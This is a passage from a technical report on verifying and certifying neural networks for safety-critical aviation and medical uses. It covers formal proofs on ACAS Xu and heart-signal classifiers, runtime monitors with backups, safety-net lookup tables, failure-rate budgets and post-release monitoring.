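Researchers have attempted fewer proofs on medical networks than on ACAS Xu. MLEAP included a heart-signal classifier as a practice case. The network sorts recordings of 188 time points into five classes (one normal, three abnormal and one unknown) with over 95% accuracy. The team used formal methods to examine how far a recording could change before its classification might change.

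Stability differed between classes. A clinician would need to know which classes were less stable, because small disturbances cause false alarms if normal beats are easily misclassified, but could hide a dangerous rhythm if abnormal beats are.

Measuring stability around every data point also exposed a recording with the wrong label. A mislabelled recording tends to lie among recordings of another class, so the region around it where the network's output matches its label is unusually small or does not exist. A maker can review the most extreme cases by hand and correct the data, even if it never submits a proof.

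The maker has to convert the radius into physical units to give such a proof clinical meaning. If the recordings are scaled so that 1 corresponds to 1.5 millivolts, a proof of stability for changes of up to 0.01 at each point covers changes of up to 15 microvolts. If moving an arm adds 50 microvolts of muscle noise, the proof does not cover that ordinary recording, which would need a radius of at least 0.033.

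The competition benchmark safeNLP deals with medical advice from chatbots. A small network with 128 hidden neurons receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers and decides whether it belongs to a category that needs special handling, such as a medical question. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted every version into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Verifiers try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

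The benchmark has a second data set, in which people ask whether they are talking to a machine. Across both data sets, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662. The refutations are hard to interpret, because most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence. The proofs apply only inside the boxes, and a patient may describe chest pain in words that the researchers did not generate, producing numbers that may lie outside the box. A medical approver would still need evidence that the boxes contain what patients really type.

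Insulin control should suit verifiers much better. A network that predicts glucose has a few inputs with physical units, so the properties from the bearing estimator carry over almost directly. For instance, more insulin should never raise the predicted glucose if everything else stays the same. A counterexample would be clinically serious because a controller that used the prediction could respond to low glucose by adding insulin. As with the altimeter, the region would have to cover the full range of the sensor's error.

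### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the cases with published counts. For the crater classifier, the remaining images have no verdict.

| Network | Inputs | Region | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 |
| Quadrotor controller | 6 | Rings of states around the target | 68 | 12 |
| Taxiing controller with generated images | 4 | Ranges of position, angle and surroundings | 59 | 1 |
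| Bearing life | 400–800 | Mostly a few readings around a test point | 45 | 17 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | Boxes around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 |
| Crater classifier, 2 levels | One per pixel | Tiny changes around each image | 157 | None reported |

The number of parameters does not explain the pattern. The taxiing network is about 15 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, yet its proofs still cover ranges of positions. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each query covered only a local region around a particular photograph. The queries allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

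Whether a proof can cover a network's operating conditions depends largely on how many inputs vary at once and whether an engineer can explain what each one represents. When the inputs are distances and speeds, an engineer can specify a range, explain why it is wide enough and recognise a counterexample as a real encounter. A verifier can then check the range piece by piece. When the inputs are pixels, the developer can specify only small regions around known images, and each new photograph falls outside them.

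Cofer makes a similar distinction for approval. He proposes that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could support functions up to level A, with formal methods as one way to rule out unintended behaviour, but says that complex networks cannot yet meet the same objectives. This goes further than the draft industry standard, which stops at level C for every network. The closed-loop collisions are a reason for caution, since ACAS Xu has the kind of simple inputs he describes. Such inputs make a proof possible, but engineers still have to choose a property that keeps the aircraft safe.

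Cofer also points out that functions like ACAS Xu do not strictly need machine learning, because the table already exists and the network only saves memory or computing time. The networks that are easiest to verify therefore tend to be the ones a manufacturer needs least, and perception, where learning is most useful, is the hardest to verify.

No published record shows that any of these proofs supported the approval of an aircraft function or the authorisation of a medical device. The networks are prototypes, demonstrations and benchmarks. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and identifies limited real-world validation and difficulty scaling to large models as persistent gaps. It covers academic papers and excludes documents such as approval files, many of which are confidential. A manufacturer may have submitted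 a proof without announcing it, but future applicants have no public precedent to follow.

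## Inputs that no proof covers

In service, a network can receive sensor inputs that lie outside every certified region. The proof does not cover these inputs, so the safety argument needs other support. The manufacturer can add equipment that switches the network off, test the network on such inputs, or rely on a person to catch its errors.

### Switching to a backup

*Runtime assurance* means monitoring a system in operation and intervening before it becomes unsafe. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, give preliminary recommendations from NASA for using it in civil aviation. In the arrangement they describe, each cycle works roughly like this:

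1. An input check confirms that the sensor readings are valid and sends them to the right components.
2. The network calculates its answer while a monitor examines the input, the answer or both.
3. If the monitor finds no problem, a switch passes on the network's answer.
4. Otherwise, the switch disconnects the network and connects a backup, such as a simpler conventional program.

The backup can do less than the network, as long as it keeps the aircraft safe.

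Military aircraft already carry a system of this kind, which detects that a fighter is about to hit the ground, warns the pilot and takes control if the pilot does not respond. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014–15, and NASA later credited it with saving nine lives. The record is encouraging, but the system supervises a human pilot rather than a network. The ground is also an unusually easy hazard to define, and climbing is an obvious way to escape it.

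A monitor for certified regions is simple when the network has a few numerical inputs. Checking whether five inputs lie in a box takes ten comparisons, which developers can write as ordinary code. The same kind of check would reject almost every new photograph for a camera network.

Developers of neural networks that process camera images use *out-of-distribution detection*, which estimates whether an image resembles the training data. The EASA and Daedalean research report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains that these methods are statistical tests and can't give a definite yes or no. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, one whose shape is hard to describe.

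The network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that such estimates are inaccurate in unusual conditions, so an aircraft could act on a wrong answer given with high confidence. It adds a consistency check modelled on satellite navigation, where a receiver uses extra satellites to test whether its measurements agree. This kind of check can detect outputs that contradict each other, but it can miss errors that agree.

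### A list of every mistake

A *safety net* avoids this uncertainty by storing every input that the network gets wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests the idea on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified collision-avoidance systems that advise on turns and on climbs or descents. Developers build and use the net as follows:

1. They start with a complete table that gives the right advisory at every point on a grid of inputs.
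2. They train the network on the whole table, with no separate test data, because they want it to memorise the table.
3. They run the network at every grid point and store each mistake, with the right advisory, in a lookup table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the input to the nearest grid point. If the lookup table contains that point, the system uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

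| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Memory for networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A table-only version of ACAS X would need at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Both safety nets would fit, and they agree with the original tables at every grid point. Even a poor network could match the tables at those points with a longer list of corrections.

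Running the network at every point of a finite grid proves agreement at those points, so no verifier is needed. The developers should run it with the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer, because rounding could change the result when two advisories have nearly equal scores.

The method works only if someone knows the right answer at every grid point and the grid is small enough to check. Neither is true for a runway camera. Even for collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only the grid points. For inputs that fall between them, the original systems interpolate from neighbouring entries, while the safety net rounds to a grid point.

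An earlier design, from 2021, covered continuous regions. Its developers used verifiers to compare the network with the table on 304,000 boxes, and stored the table's entries for every box where the proof failed. An incomplete verifier does little harm in this design, because an "unknown" result only adds to the stored entries, but an unsound verifier could cause the entries for a dangerous box to be left out.

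Storing the corrections may also become a problem. HCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft, whereas a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. With the same error rate and storage per correction as HCAS, the corrections for one network would need almost 900 MB. A more compact format proposed in the study would reduce this to roughly 55 MB, but a more complicated table could also cause more mistakes.

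### What must be proved about the monitor

Let C be the union of the certified regions and M the set of inputs that the monitor accepts. The safety argument needs

M ⊆ C.

If the monitor rejects inputs that the proof covers, the system uses the backup more often than necessary. If it accepts inputs that no proof covers, the network may act on them. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a monitor that rejects every input would make any network safe, but useless.

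The switch also has to act early enough for the backup to work, which depends on figures that no proof about the network supplies. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the backup is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it. Suppose that an aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the runway centre line and can drift sideways at 2 metres a second. The monitor and switch take half a second to respond, in which time the aircraft can drift 1 metre, and the backup may need another 4 metres to stop the drift. The monitor must therefore act before the aircraft is 15 − 4 − 1 = 10 metres off the line.

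Brat and Pai also recommend that the monitor and backup keep working in the conditions that cause the network to fail. For example, a second camera is a poor monitor if fog obscures the view of both. Repeated switching between the network and the backup must not make the aircraft unstable. The monitor's level of assurance must match the severity of the worst accident it is meant to prevent.

Experts disagree about how much design-time assurance a runtime monitor can replace. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. Brat and Pai would still require the developer to assure the network, because the network and monitor could interact in unexpected ways.

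Cima and colleagues also deny that a monitor and backup can be a general alternative to guarantees about the network. A taxiing aircraft can brake as a backup, but stopping on an active runway may be dangerous. Recognising danger can also be as hard as the network's own task, in which case they would rather add the extra complexity to the network. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures and does not make the network do its job. These objections are strong for runway detection but weaker for an insulin pump where a few lines of code can limit the dose.

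### A failure budget

A proof can reduce the amount of testing a manufacturer needs. Let d be the number of demands on the network per hour, q the share of demands outside the proved region and p the probability of failure on such a demand. If the network never fails inside the region, its failure rate per hour is approximately

F = d × q × p.

Suppose a hypothetical function receives one demand an hour, and 1% of demands fall outside the region the proof covers. A target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour then allows the probability of failure on each of those demands, p, to be at most 10⁻³. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs n independent trials on such demands without a failure, where (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This requires n to be about 3/p, or 3,000 trials.

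| Target per hour | Allowed failure probability outside the region | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | About 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | About 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million |

All these trials must use inputs outside the proved region. Ordinary flying would take about 300,000 hours to produce 3,000 such inputs, which is as long as the manufacturer would need without any proof. The proof saves time only if engineers can generate these inputs deliberately and in realistic proportions. A simulator that runs one trial a second could finish 3,000 trials in 50 minutes and 30 million in about 350 days.

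The strictest target therefore looks achievable, but mainly because this function is called on so rarely. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli acknowledge the same exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. They add that flight controls typically process ten or more inputs a second. At ten inputs a second, with the other assumptions unchanged, the 10⁻⁹ target would require about a trillion trials, which would take about 3,400 years.

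The trials must also be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of successes may only mean that the inputs happened to be easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make a reliability estimate extremely optimistic. If 3,000 images come from ten flights, and images from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, the manufacturer effectively has ten trials, and ten successes show only that the failure probability is below about 26%.

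The other figures in the budget can be wrong too. If the share of demands outside the region is 5% instead of 1%, meeting the 10⁻⁵ target takes 15,000 trials. A failure rate of one in 100 million demands inside the region, perhaps because of a bug in the verifier, would alone be ten times the 10⁻⁹ target.

A monitor can relax the requirement on the network, but its contribution is hard to calculate. Suppose the network fails on one in 100 demands outside the region, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those demands. If the failures were independent, both would occur on one in 10,000 of these demands, well within the allowance for the 10⁻⁵ target. But if the same unusual images cause both failures, the rate could be one in 100, which is ten times the allowance.

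For this reason, engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, as *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) explains. But if one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect, multiplying the other channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple one is not perfect gives a conservative bound on the probability that both fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) extends the analysis to monitored designs proposed for aircraft, including the danger that a monitor intervenes when it should not.

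For example, an assessor might accept that the network fails on one in 10,000 demands outside the region, and that the monitor and backup have a one in 1,000 chance of containing any flaw. The product is 10⁻⁷, the most the strictest target allows. A proof about the monitor would be good evidence for the second figure, but that figure would still be a judgement. The network could hardly be the perfect channel, because failures in machine-learning models are too easy to find, as Bensalem and colleagues observe.

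### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl's 2026 proposal would replace proof with a statistical certificate based on random sampling. The authority would fix the range of disturbances that the network has to withstand, as well as the limit on its failure probability. Levy and Perl divide this limit among different conditions:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … + ωₖPₖ ≤ δ.

Here δ is the overall limit, ωᵢ is how often condition i occurs, and Pᵢ is the probability of failure in that condition. If glare affects 2% of demands and the network fails on one in 10,000 of those, glare contributes 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the overall probability of failure.

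The proposal has practical advantages. The developer doesn't need to reveal the weights, and an outside body can repeat the same test against the same limit after an update. The proposal also requires the authority to state publicly what failure rate it accepts.

The automatic braking example is less convincing because Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for it. They also compare their limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour with a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, the limit per image would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is even further beyond what sampling can show.

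The certificate doesn't apply to inputs outside the chosen range, such as weather that nobody included. Levy and Perl would use a runtime monitor to detect these inputs and trigger a fallback. The manufacturer therefore still has to recognise inputs that the evidence doesn't cover, whether that evidence comes from sampling or from a proof.

### Do the most critical functions need a proof?

The difficulty of testing suggests an argument for making proofs compulsory:

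1. The most critical functions may fail at most about once in a billion hours.
2. Testing cannot show that a network meets this target.
3. Only a proof can.
4. Authorities should therefore require a proof of the network.

The billion-hour target applies to the whole function, and designers can use several channels to meet it. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment can confirm independence at this level. Two networks trained on similar images are especially likely to make the same mistakes. A camera network and a satellite receiver have less in common, so redundancy between them is more credible.

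The claim about testing is strong for functions with frequent demands. Butler and Finelli also considered predicting reliability from the rate at which developers find and fix bugs. Under their model, developers of one program would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous vehicles. Engineers can combine test results with other evidence, but the other evidence has to justify very strong confidence before testing begins.

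The third premise is the weakest, because authorities already approve level A software on the basis of development assurance, without formal proofs. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that this assurance depends on tracing code to requirements, which trained weights make impossible. But the developer can still use a conventional monitor and backup, and assure or prove those instead.

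A proof can't show that the target is met unless the formal property covers everything the target depends on. The early ACAS Xu networks satisfy many proved properties and can still cause collisions. Under the Overarching Properties, a proof supports correctness but not intent.

The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that for a level A function with frequent demands, the applicant needs more than statistical evidence for at least one component that can keep the aircraft safe. That component doesn't have to be the network if engineers can build a simple monitor and a reliable backup. If they can't, as in a landing guided only by a camera, the safety case depends on guarantees about the network that nobody can yet provide, and an authority would have good reason to refuse approval.

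### Doctors and monitoring after release

In medicine, a doctor often acts as both monitor and backup. In the earlier screening example, the network missed five of 100 tumours and the doctor caught four of them. If the doctor trusted the network too much and caught only two, three patients would go undiagnosed instead of one, even though the network had not changed.

Levy and Perl cite legal research for the view that human oversight of fast automated systems is limited and prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how many errors a radiologist would catch with a particular device. A maker can measure that in a reader study that includes scans the network has wrongly cleared. If doctors catch the tumour in 40 of 50 such scans, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. The rate could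 be lower in practice, because doctors may be more careful in a study than at the end of a night shift.

Oversight works only if the doctor sees the case in time. If a device removes apparently healthy scans from the queue, the doctor can't correct its misses. An insulin pump makes a decision every five minutes, which is too often for anyone to review, so it needs an automatic safeguard.

Monitoring after release can reveal problems that the original study could not, such as those caused by a new scanner or different patients. Cima and colleagues mention that when Google and its partners deployed a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, changing image conditions were among the problems they noted.

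Monitoring takes longer to reveal such a problem when errors take longer to come to light. Suppose 100 patients in a screening programme have tumours each year, and the maker investigates if it learns that the network has missed more than ten. At the expected sensitivity of 95%, this threshold produces a false alarm in about 1% of years. If a new scanner reduces sensitivity to 85%, the maker has a 90% chance of noticing within a year, provided that every missed tumour comes to light. If only half do, the chance falls to about 13%. A missed tumour may cause no symptoms for years, so the lower figure could be more realistic.

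The maker can get a warning before diagnoses arrive by tracking the brightness of scans or the share of scans that the network flags. But these measures can change for harmless reasons, and they may stay the same while the network starts to miss one rare type of tumour.

Errors in an insulin pump could come to light much sooner. In the earlier example, 100,000 patients would receive a total of about 29 dangerous doses a day. Monitoring might reveal the fault within days, but some patients would already have received dangerous doses.
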